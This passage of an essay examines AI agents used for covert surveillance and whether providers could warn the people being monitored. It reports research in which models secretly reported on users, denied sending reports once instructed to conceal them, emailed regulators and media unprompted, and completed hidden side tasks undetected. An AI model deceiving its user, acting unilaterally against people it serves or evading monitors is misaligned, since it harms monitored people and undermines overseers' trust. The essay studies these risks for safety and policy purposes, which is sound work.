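The case also shows how easily a reader can misjudge someone's records. The lawyers cite a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent plans. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, suggests that the title probably refers to the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnea can deprive a fetus of oxygen. The post calls this guesswork, but it is at least as plausible as the lawyers' reading. The post also objects that the judge cut off the man's access in a case to which he was not a party, so he had no chance to explain. A user would have the same complaint if a provider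 reported him to the monitored person without asking him first.

According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, another intended victim, a North Carolina man, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police.

American law does not clearly require an AI company to warn anybody. Therapists often have to warn people whom a patient credibly threatens, and OpenAI would have a similar duty if Doe's claim that it negligently failed to warn her succeeded. Bryan Choi of the University of Colorado Boulder told TechCentral.ie that a chatbot lacks the "special relationship" that a therapist has with a patient, which makes such claims hard to win. Sharma adds that therapists, unlike AI companies, have a licence and training in assessing threats. The order of 13 April was temporary and did not settle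 whether OpenAI had a duty to warn Doe.

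## Telling an agent to hide what it does

A man who has an agent summarise a shared inbox every morning can also instruct it not to tell anybody. Whether that prevents an alert depends on where the alert would come from, because the instruction goes to the AI model, which controls only part of what other people can find out.

### Three places where a disclosure can arise

An agent is a model plus ordinary software. The model takes the user's request and selects the next step. The software carries out that step, such as opening a page or sending an email, and passes the result back to the model. With most commercial agents, the model runs on the provider's servers, which can record all of its inputs and outputs.

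| Where a disclosure can arise | Example | Who controls it | Effect of telling the agent to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own words | The agent answers truthfully when someone asks whether it has sent a report about them | Anyone whose instructions the model follows | Can suppress the disclosure or replace it with a lie |
| The software around the model | A line in each web request that identifies the agent to the website | The company that built the agent, and sometimes the customer who configures it | None, unless the software leaves the choice to the user or the model |
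| The provider's servers | A log of requests and actions, from which the provider could send an alert | The provider | None, and the order itself enters the log |

The man's order can therefore keep the model from disclosing what it does, but it can't by itself delete a record on the provider's servers. The order adds to that record, because the server receives the demand for secrecy along with the request. The demand alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since people planning a surprise party want secrecy too. A misleading account of his purpose can still affect how the provider's software or staff assess the record.

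### Agents that reported on their own users

The best measurements of how models respond when told to keep quiet come from fictional scenarios set in offices, schools and police forces. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces SurveilBench, a set of 330 such scenarios for testing how easily an organisation could turn an agent against the person using it. Of these, 303 contain something an agent might report and 27 are harmless.

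In each scenario the agent gets 11 files: five that together contain the evidence, five routine documents and a list of contacts. Some of the evidence concerns public dangers, such as a company playing down fires caused by its batteries. Some concerns internal matters, such as an employee using the company's computers for a personal project. The rest is private, for example signs that somebody is looking for another job, supports a political cause or belongs to a religion. The agent's only task is to summarise the files, but it can also send email.

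The researchers ran ten models through each scenario three times. At first the standing instructions told the agent to work according to its values and didn't mention reporting. Six of the ten models reported somebody anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than 90% of scenarios and GLM 5.1 in more than 35%, while the other four did so in only a small share. (The paper's abstract gives a lower range, "at least 3–30%".)

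They then had another model rewrite the standing instructions to favour reporting, which took a few rounds and cost less than $12. With the new instructions, nine of the ten models reported between 75% and 97% of scenarios, while GPT 5.4 mini reported under 20%. The researchers had tuned the instructions only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the instructions also worked on models from several other companies. An organisation that wanted to do this would not need to tailor its instructions to each model.

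Most of the models reported nothing in the 27 harmless scenarios, and the few others reported fewer than 10% of them. This is weak evidence of the precision that Jeong and colleagues infer, because they had used the same scenarios to tune the instructions, and 27 is too few to reveal a low rate of false reports. Even a false-flag rate of 0.1% made most alerts wrong in the invented example of a provider with 10 million users.

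The researchers tested whether four models would hide the reports they sent: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT 5.4 and Kimi K2.6. After the agent had finished, the user asked whether it had contacted anyone about the data. All four models answered truthfully every time when they had no instruction to keep the report secret. After the researchers added that instruction, the models admitted to fewer than 10% of the reports they had sent.

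This is the clearest measurement of how easily a model can be made to stop disclosing what it does. Models that were completely honest by default nearly always denied the report after a small change to instructions that the user couldn't alter. The test covered only four models and one kind of question, so other models might disclose more reliably.

The user would have been unlikely to notice from the agent's work, either. In the scenarios about public dangers, summaries by agents that had also emailed a report scored only 0.2 to 1.8 points lower on a 100-point scale.

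Jeong and colleagues also tried the idea on a commercial product, Anthropic's Claude Cowork. In their demonstration, an academic adviser supplies a doctoral student with an agent, and the student asks it for a to-do list. The agent finds a job offer among the student's files and tells the adviser about it. The researchers got this result after only a few revisions of the instructions. They ran the demonstration among themselves and knew of no real case of an organisation using an agent this way.

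### From an employer to a partner or parent

The tests assume that an organisation supplies the agent, writes its standing instructions and stops the user from changing them or switching the agent off. Some households come close to this. A father might set up a homework assistant on his daughter's tablet and have it tell him whom she writes to. A husband who has always managed the family's computers might do the same with his wife's email assistant. Freed and colleagues found that many abusers already owned the victim's phone or controlled her accounts, so writing the agent's instructions would take little extra effort. Jeong and colleagues mention domestic abuse as a likely extension, particularly where one family member uses an agent that another has configured, but they didn't test it.

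The concealment result applies fairly directly in these homes. If the daughter asked the assistant whether it had told anyone about her messages, its answer would depend on the instructions her father had written. If he could read the conversation, he would also learn that she was suspicious.

The reporting rates carry over less well to the home. Job titles, compliance teams and official contact lists all make a workplace report look legitimate, and a model might refuse an instruction from a husband that it would accept from an employer. Or it might comply more often, because families share a great deal. The documents also pack a lot of evidence into a few files, whereas a real inbox contains mostly receipts and newsletters. Jeong and colleagues assume that employees know about their organisation's monitoring policies, even if they don't know what the agent has sent, but a wife whose husband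 has rigged her email assistant doesn't know about the monitoring or what the assistant has sent.

An instruction to stay silent makes little difference in most of the monitoring described in the previous section. When a man asks his own agent to read a former partner's posts, he is both the user and the person giving the instructions, so the agent has nothing to hide from him. The former partner never speaks to the agent, so she can't ask what it is doing and would hear nothing even without the instruction. The instruction matters when the agent writes to her or when she is the one using it.

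### The model that reported the monitoring

One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sometimes sent what were in effect alerts, as a monitored person might hope. In the 108 scenarios about private matters, it often concluded that the employer was improperly watching its staff. Without being told to report anything, it emailed complaints about the monitoring to government bodies in 36% of runs and to the media in 4%.

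The emails would have been poor alerts. They went to regulators or journalists, so the employee, who most needed to know, might never have heard of them. Some went to addresses that weren't in the contact list. A regulator who received one would have had to work out whether the employee was real and whether the agent had understood the files.

In the same scenarios, the model also reported the behaviour of the employee it seemed to be defending, to government bodies in 61% of runs and to the media in 24%. If an employee's files showed support for a political cause, an agent could have sent that information to the state. An agent could also endanger a woman living with an abuser by contacting the police without asking her.

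The complaints also depended on the agent's instructions. Under the instructions that favoured reporting, Gemini almost never emailed outsiders about private matters and reported the employees to their employer instead. An organisation could apparently prevent complaints to a regulator by giving the agent a clear procedure to follow. Other models also complained about the monitoring, but in only a handful of runs.

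"Unprompted" also needs some qualification, because the baseline instructions invited the agent to act on its values and the files included contact details for regulators and the press. An agent that a man has only asked to summarise a profile has neither that invitation nor those contact details, so complaints of this kind would probably be rarer.

### When people refuse and machines comply

A jealous partner who wanted someone followed used to need a willing friend or a private investigator, either of whom might refuse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, measured how much protection such refusals offer and whether machines offer the same. The study compared people and models that had received the same dishonest instructions, though none of its 13 experiments involved monitoring anyone.

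In one game, a player rolled a die in private and earned one US cent for each point reported. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else who would do the reporting, then gave the instructions to both AI models and human helpers, who earned money for following them. In a second game, about tax, players earned money in a sorting task and had to declare it, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross.

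People followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions that asked for complete dishonesty, even though refusing cost them money. The models followed about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. The models complied just as readily with instructions meant for a human helper, so the wording doesn't explain the difference.

Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings added to the instructions. A general reminder about fairness helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting the die roll, and the ban worked best at the end of the user's message. A provider can easily tell every agent to respect other people, but it can't foresee every task and write a specific ban for each.

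About 95% of players were honest when they reported their own rolls, but only about 15% were when a machine did the reporting and they just set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. Köbis and colleagues think a vague goal makes cheating easier because nobody has to ask for it explicitly. A man who would be ashamed to search a former girlfriend's accounts himself might similarly ask an agent to "keep me up to date" on her.

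This is limited evidence about covert monitoring. A misreported die roll has no identifiable victim, so models that would lie about one might still refuse to stalk a woman. Newer models have also long since replaced the ones tested, which were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Köbis and colleagues also point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A provider may keep a log, which a friend watching somebody's house would not.

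### Newer models, and what their makers ask of them

SurveilBench tested newer models than Köbis and colleagues did, but developers have since replaced those too. The results of Anthropic's later tests are mixed. Jeong and colleagues cite the company's report on Claude Fable 5 as showing high refusal rates on a set of tasks that included surveillance. In June 2026 Anthropic said it had updated its tests for tracking and surveillance requests, and that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as an earlier model on its safety tests. That comparison also covers other subjects, such as users' wellbeing and bias, so it doesn't show how often the model would help a stalker.

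Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bears more directly on concealment. The September report covers tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, and describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When standing instructions asked it to state something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. It was also somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to believe users who claimed authorisation but offered no way to check.

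Both weaknesses matter here. A model might consider it harmless to tell a wife that her email assistant shares nothing, and it can't verify a husband's claim that she has agreed to the monitoring. The September results don't show how the model would respond in either case. The model refused requests to misuse agents for malicious coding or computer tasks about as often as its recent predecessors did.

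The model was also among the most capable Anthropic had tested at completing a hidden side task without detection, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the next version, released in November, was even better at covert tasks, though Anthropic did not think this overturned its safety case. A model that can hide its work won't necessarily do so for a stalker, but a provider that relied on a second program to catch a disobedient agent would find it harder to do so.

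Tests are becoming less informative. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. A model that refuses to lie to a fictional employee in a test might answer a real one differently.

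Some of these results fall short of the developers' own written rules. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values the company trains Claude to have, says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. It also lists not deceiving third parties among the standards of a good professional. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, had a narrower main honesty rule in 2025, which was not to mislead the user.

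Under either rule, the daughter with the homework assistant should get an honest answer because she is the assistant's user. An agent that posed as an old school friend to find out where a woman works would clearly break Anthropic's rule, but OpenAI's main rule wouldn't cover her. A ban on deception protects a person much less when an agent reads her public posts and never contacts her. A model could monitor her this way while following the honesty rules perfectly, so any protection would have to come from the separate rules against surveillance.

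### Whether agents identify themselves to websites

If the model can't be relied on to disclose that it is an agent, the software around it might do so. Every browser sends websites a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the program making the request. An agent's developer can put the agent's name there and keep it there whatever the model is told. This is the simplest form of the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed.

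*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Only seven published both a stable user-agent string and a list of network addresses, which together let a website check whether a visitor is the agent named in the string. Six used strings like Chrome's and connected over ordinary home or local connections, so their visits resembled a person's.

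Anyone can send a plain string that names somebody else's agent. Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent had a stronger check. It attached a digital signature to each request, and a website could verify the signature using a key that OpenAI had published. An email service could use such a signature to recognise the agent at sign-in and mention it in the login notice to the account holder.

The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, not on tests of how the agents behaved. Some of the 21 may identify themselves even if their documentation doesn't mention it. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The figures are also almost a year old, and these products change quickly.

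Companies that make agents for businesses mostly leave it to those businesses to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. This is reasonable for a shop's customer-service agent, since the shop knows who its customers are. It works badly when an employer uses the agent to monitor staff, because the employer is then responsible for disclosing the agent and is the only party with a reason not to.

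### Amazon, Perplexity and a missing line of text

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep an agent anonymous. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. Perplexity chose not to send a string that would have let Amazon detect and block the agent when a user switched it on. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

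Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers. In March 2026 a judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site, finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the federal law, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. An appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August. It reasoned that the user's own browser was communicating with Amazon, so the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers. On 10 September the court left that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerns only the temporary ban, and the lawsuit can continue.

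The ruling doesn't give developers a general right to hide their agents, but it weakens one legal threat that might have pushed developers to identify them. Perplexity says it is defending people's right to choose their own AI. The argument has some merit, because a website that can recognise an agent can also block it to protect the site's advertising. If every site did this, honest developers would lose customers to developers whose agents pass as people.

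*Building Responsible AI Agents*, by the lawyers Melcher, Culp and Harned, nevertheless recommends that agents identify themselves to the platforms they visit and that developers build disclosure and audit logs into the software from the start. The lawyers argue that platforms may be more willing to admit such agents and less likely to sue. They have shops and publishers in mind, but an agent that identified itself would give an email service the same information.

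Amazon couldn't tell that an agent was visiting, but the agent sent screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions for each step. For a monitored person, this is the most useful detail of the case. If a man used such an agent to read his partner's inbox, the agent might look like an ordinary browser to the email service, but its provider might receive images of her messages.

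The provider could later act on its records only for as long as it keeps them. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, anyone who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A month of records would show a daily habit of reading somebody's posts, but not that it had gone on for a year. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no data, and if someone runs an agent without a provider, no provider receives any.

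A provider can also intervene before any record matters. In SurveilBench, OpenAI's filters blocked 35 of the 303 reportable scenarios for both of its models. The blocked scenarios varied widely, and Jeong and colleagues couldn't tell why the filters blocked them. The filters may have reacted to something in the files other than the surveillance.

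## Moving to an agent that warns nobody

A provider can send alerts only about its own users. Suppose one large company announced that it would tell people when somebody used its agent to monitor them covertly. A man who wants a nightly summary of his girlfriend's messages could type the same request into a competitor's agent. He wouldn't need to learn anything new, because all these agents take instructions in ordinary language.

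Even if every large company sent alerts, he could use an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download. If he runs it on his own computer, no provider receives his request, so there is nobody to review it or warn his girlfriend.

Switching products is less effective against tracker alerts than it would be against alerts from AI agent providers. Tracker alerts run on the monitored person's phone, so a stalker can look for a different tag but usually can't choose which phone detects it. A provider alert exists only if the person doing the monitoring chooses a provider that sends them. The users who care most about secrecy would leave first, and those who stayed would be mostly careless or wrongly suspected. A company that expected alerts to drive customers away would also have a good reason never to introduce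 them.

### What an agent without a provider can do

Open-weight models are already good enough for this kind of work. Several of them, such as GLM 5.1, reported on their users in the SurveilBench tests. They had to read a set of files, pick out the evidence and email somebody about it, which is probably harder than summarising one person's inbox. A model's refusals also protect people less once its weights are public, because anyone with the right skills can retrain it to refuse less and share the result.

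The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people who want to use one pay a company to run it. That company receives the same kind of records as any other provider, whether or not it looks at them. Smaller models run on a good laptop. They make more mistakes on long tasks, but handling ten messages a night is a short task.

Chatting with a small model at home takes little more skill than installing any other program, but having it sign in to an account every night and recover from errors takes more skill and patience. Nobody seems to have measured how many untrained people could manage it.

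An agent running on the user's own computer would still leave a record of its sign-in with the email service. But the request, which is the best evidence of what the user is trying to do, would stay on that computer.

### Whether offenders move on

Criminologists use the term "displacement" for crime that moves to another place, target or method. Many people long assumed that this always happens when somebody blocks a crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested that assumption against 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it happens, for example by fitting better locks.

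The evaluations checked for displacement 572 times. They also checked for the opposite effect, in which the benefits spread and crime falls beyond what the project covered. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results by type of move:

| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement found | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
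| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The percentages are shares of checks, not of offenders. Researchers saw some crime move in about one check in four, which could mean that many offenders moved or only a few. For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that moved to nearby places with the crime prevented, and on average the projects prevented more crime than they moved. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a later review of police operations in particular areas, also concluded that displacement is "far from inevitable" and that benefits are more likely to spread than crime is to move.

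This is good evidence against assuming that everyone would switch agents, but the finding that benefits spread applies poorly to agents. Nearly half the checks concerned moves to another place, and these account for two thirds of the cases in which benefits spread. In the other 300 checks, researchers found displacement 28% of the time and spreading benefits only 17% of the time. A man who changes agents is changing his method, and researchers checked for changes of method just 49 times.

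A stalker wants to follow one particular person, so he can't switch to an easier target the way a burglar can try another house if the first has a good lock. He has to find another method or stop.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether offenders move depends mainly on how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives and how close the next opportunity is. People who offend because it is easy tend to stop when it gets harder. If the local supermarket hires a guard, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. But for someone using an AI agent, the next opportunity is another website that works much the same way. Running a model at home is less familiar, so it should deter more people.

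Motivation is harder to judge. The Center suggests that offenders driven by emotion are less likely to move on once their situation changes. This may fit a man whose jealousy fades after a breakup, but it is less likely to fit one who has followed his former wife for years.

The Center also warns that research may undercount displacement, because some offenders switch to crimes that are harder to detect. Moving from a commercial agent to a model run at home would be such a switch. The provider would record a fall in covert monitoring even if everyone who switched had continued it.

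### Attack sites that closed and reopened

A study of illegal websites known as booters gives a closer comparison with software. Customers pay these sites to flood somebody's website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need almost no technical skill. Police in several countries seized 49 of the sites' web addresses in December 2022 and another 13 in May 2023. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) ran the notice shown at the seized addresses so they could record who visited and where they went next.

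About 653,000 network addresses visited a seized site. A quarter of them visited more than one, and fewer than 1% visited more than ten. Of the 48 services closed in the first wave, 25 reopened at new web addresses, half of them within 19 hours. Although most kept nearly the same name, the new web addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had.

Attacks fell by 20–40% worldwide after the first wave of takedowns but recovered within about six weeks. Some of the fall may have been the usual Christmas dip. The second wave had no clear effect on attacks, and all 11 services it closed reopened. The two largest booters survived both waves, and the recovery came mostly from small new services.

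Vu and colleagues conclude that closing suppliers may not be enough while demand persists. Their figures don't show what share of customers gave up. Three quarters of visitors tried only one seized site, but some of them may have found a working one, since the researchers could not track visits to sites that the police had not seized. Several people can also share one network address, and one person can use several.

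A provider alert would put less pressure on people to switch than a seizure would, because the agent would keep working. But it might frighten them more, because the person they are watching could find out.

### Convenience and borrowed skill

Most people who monitor a partner use whatever tools are at hand. Freed and colleagues heard far more about ordinary location services than about spyware. The booter customers were similarly careless. Although they were breaking the law, only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a known proxy, which hides a visitor's network address. People like this may never read a provider's policy on alerts, let alone change providers because of it.

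But convenience doesn't always favour the monitored person. If a man who lives with his girlfriend hears that an agent might reveal his monitoring, he may find it easiest to keep monitoring her by looking through her phone when she leaves it on the bedside table.

The need for technical skill is also a weaker barrier than it looks, because people sell tools that replace it. Booters sell denial-of-service attacks by subscription. Silenced AirTags were on sale within a year of the first AirTag, and stalkerware comes with instructions for the installer. A seller could just as easily build an app around an open-weight model, and the buyer would have to enter little more than a name and a password. The seller would have all the records a provider has, but would not want to warn anyone.

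Agents can make up for a user's lack of skill. Chan and colleagues point out that what an agent can do depends less on its user's expertise than it did with earlier tools, since nobody has to guide each step. A user could even ask a mainstream agent to help set up a private one. The provider would have no reason to suspect him, because plenty of people ask for that to keep companies from reading their medical or business papers.

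The argument from convenience probably holds for the first people to encounter an alert, since most of them will be using the agent they already have. It will weaken if someone starts selling a ready-made agent that warns nobody.

### A switching model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how much depends on switching. Divide the people who would covertly monitor somebody with a provider's agent into three shares that add up to 1. After the provider introduces alerts, a share q give up monitoring altogether, a share s switch to something that sends no alert, and a share r stay. Of those who stay, the provider detects a share w and reaches the monitored person. The share who go on monitoring without any warning is then:

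s + r × (1 − w)

Take w to be 0.36, which would be the result if the provider detected 60% of the monitoring and reached 60% of the people concerned. All the numbers are invented. For 1,000 would-be monitors, they give:

| | Few switch (q = 0.3, s = 0.2, r = 0.5) | Many switch (q = 0.1, s = 0.6, r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 300 | 100 |
| Switch | 200 | 600 |
| Stay, and the monitored person gets a warning | 180 | 108 |
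| Stay, with no warning | 320 | 192 |
| All unwarned monitoring | 520 (0.52) | 792 (0.79) |

The same provider with the same detector leaves about half the monitoring unwarned in one case and about four fifths in the other. Changing one assumption at a time shows what would help most:

| Change | Unwarned if few switch | Unwarned if many switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 792 |
| w rises from 0.36 to 0.46 | 470 | 762 |
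| 100 of those who switch stay instead | 484 | 756 |
| 100 of those who switch give up instead | 420 | 692 |
| w rises to 1, so every alert works | 200 | 600 |

The share of stalkers who switch to an agent that warns nobody matters most, because better detection can't help their targets. If 600 switch, even a perfect alert leaves 600 people unwarned. The reason others don't switch also matters. Persuading 100 stalkers to give up helps nearly three times as many targets as keeping them with a provider that catches about a third of stalkers.

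No known study has measured any of these quantities for AI agents. The 26% from the crime reviews can't stand in for s because it is a share of checks. The quarter of booter visitors who tried a second seized site can't either, because nobody knows what the other visitors did.

The model is crude in other ways. It treats everyone who monitors as equally dangerous, though the ones who switch may be the most determined. It counts a warning as a success even if an abuser reads it first. It also assumes that a man who switches to a hidden tag triggers no alert, though his girlfriend's phone might well detect the tag. Still, without alerts none of the 1,000 would be warned, so even the worse case is an improvement. In that case, 100 people would no longer be monitored, and 108 would know they were being monitored.

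A provider could try to raise q by telling users about its alerts when they make a suspicious request. Vu and colleagues describe a British precedent from 2017 and 2018, when the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people looking for booters that using them was illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and coincided with six months of flat demand for attacks on British targets, while attacks on other countries rose. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. A warning might put off casual users of an agent in the same way if it kept appearing, but determined users would also learn from it that they should go elsewhere.

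### Services that agents can't avoid

If the largest providers all followed the same rule on alerts, people could not avoid alerts by switching among them. But the rule would bind only the companies that joined, and it could take years to agree on. The tag makers' shared standard at the IETF is still unfinished after more than two years. The rule also could not cover a model that someone runs on their own computer.

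Rules for the accounts that agents enter would cover more cases. An agent that reads an inbox over the internet has to go through the email service, no matter where the agent runs. A law could require such services to notify the account holder, on more than one device, of every new sign-in and every newly connected app. The service wouldn't need to recognize the agent, so a disguised agent would trigger the notice too. But the notice couldn't include the purpose of the sign-in, and it would have the same weaknesses as today's login notices. It also wouldn't help someone whose public posts an agent reads.

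Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help oversee large deployments of agents that no provider runs. These companies might notice a business that ran thousands of nightly summaries for paying customers, but one man's summary uses too little computing power to stand out.

App stores could refuse agents sold for watching a partner. The Cambridge study by Vijay and colleagues found that Google's rules on stalkerware mostly pushed the forbidden functions onto developers' own websites. Developers also protested against Google's 2018 limits on messages and call logs, according to the study, which suggests that the limits hurt them. The study also cites an experiment in which researchers put their own spyware app on Google Play, where it remained available for weeks. A store would find a general-purpose agent even harder to judge, because its code is harmless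 and the request to spy comes later, from the user.

Search engines and payment companies can make sellers harder to find and to pay. Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests about booters between April and August 2024. By the time Vu and colleagues wrote, the sites had almost vanished from search results. In 2017, PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. The sellers' income fell sharply, and they moved to cryptocurrency, which many customers find less convenient.

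These measures all work against people who sell a service. A person who downloads a free model has no subscription for a payment company to cut off and may never open an app store. The remaining problem would still be smaller than if anyone with a grudge could buy a ready-made spying agent. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary of the booter research on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, similarly argues that it would be a win if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of a casual tool for teenagers.

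### Cases against stalkerware makers

American authorities have had some success against sellers of covert monitoring, and two of their cases led to notices for the people monitored. The first concerned SpyFone, whose apps let a buyer read another person's messages and track their location. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, banned the company behind SpyFone, Support King, and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. It also ordered them to delete the illegally collected data and notify the owners of the monitored phones.

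According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the notice was to appear on the phone and begin "Someone may have secretly monitored your phone." It would also say that the software no longer worked but the phone might still be unsafe, and give the number of a domestic abuse hotline. The notice closely resembles a provider alert, though a government agency had to order it.

The notice had the same problem as a scanner's warning, because an abuser who checked the phone could read it. The company also had to email its customers about the settlement, so an abuser would have learned that the monitoring had ended, but he would at least have had an explanation other than his partner finding the app.

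Some of the business seems to have continued. TechCrunch's *Support King, banned by FTC, linked to new stalkerware operation* reported in December 2022 that another maker, SpyPhone, had bought SpyFone's web address. Customers who tried to sign in to SpyFone landed on SpyPhone's site, so they didn't have to look for an alternative. Techdirt's *Stalkerware Banned By The FTC Is Still Doing Plenty Of Stalking* reports that the same investigation found developers who worked for Support King were also running a newer product called SpyTrac.

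The ban has nevertheless outlasted the company. In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel or relax the order, arguing that SpyFone had closed and that the order burdened his other businesses. The FTC replied that the closure was an intended result of the order, which binds him personally. It also noted that he had not always complied. In March 2023 its staff had told him that his data-security programme and the outside assessment of it fell short. The commissioners refused his request 2–0 on 8 December 2025 (date from EPIC's *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO’s Attempt to Evade Consent Decree*, 2025).

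New York's attorney general reached a similar settlement in 2023 with Patrick Hinchy and 16 companies he ran. They had to pay $410,000 and, according to EFF, make their apps alert the people being monitored. These alerts go further than the SpyFone notice, which came after the monitoring had stopped. If the companies comply, they no longer sell covert monitoring, and a customer who wants secrecy has a reason to buy from someone else.

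Criminal cases are much rarer. Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, advertised his software to people who wanted to spy on a spouse and said in a promotional video that the person using the phone wouldn't be able to see it. He pleaded guilty in January 2026, and in April a judge fined him $5,000 and gave him no prison time beyond the one day he had already served. Smalley reports in *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* that federal investigators had been looking into more than 100 stalkerware companies since June 2021.

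CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* adds that the maker of StealthGenie, convicted in 2014, also avoided prison but paid $500,000. A $5,000 fine is unlikely to worry the owner of a profitable business. pcTattletale had already shut down in 2024 after a data breach, so the prosecution didn't close it.

Closing a seller can still do lasting damage if customers have to find and trust a new one. In 2017 the Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, an anonymous online market, and later shut it down. *Lost in the Dream* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) found that few of its sellers simply moved to another market. Many started again under new names and lost their reputations. A stalkerware company that changes its name also loses some of its reputation, unless it can redirect its old customers as SpyFone's web address did.

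The same laws could apply to someone who sold an AI agent for spying on partners. Fleming's crime was making or selling a product knowing that people would mainly use it to intercept communications secretly. The FTC accused SpyFone of selling secret monitoring without taking reasonable steps to ensure that buyers used it lawfully. A developer who publishes a general-purpose open-weight model does not obviously do either, even if a few people use the model to read a partner's messages.

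### Whether the law requires a notice

The notices in the SpyFone and New York cases came from settlements with particular companies. The best-known laws on AI transparency contain no general duty to give such notices. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule would cover an agent that wrote to the monitored person, but not one that only read her posts.

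Two other parts of the Act come closer. Anyone who uses a system that infers people's emotions, or categorizes them by their bodily features, must inform the people exposed to it. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk AI system on them, including one that monitors and evaluates their performance and behavior. But both duties exempt people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so neither applies to a jealous partner.

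California's 2018 bot law is narrower. It forbids using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and a stalker is not trying to do either.

European data-protection law has a similar gap. It generally requires anyone who obtains someone's personal data from another source to tell that person, but it exempts purely personal or household activity. A European manager who has an agent read an employee's messages may therefore have to notify the employee. A husband who has an agent read his wife's messages may be breaking criminal laws on stalking or computer misuse, but those laws do not require anyone to tell her while it is happening.
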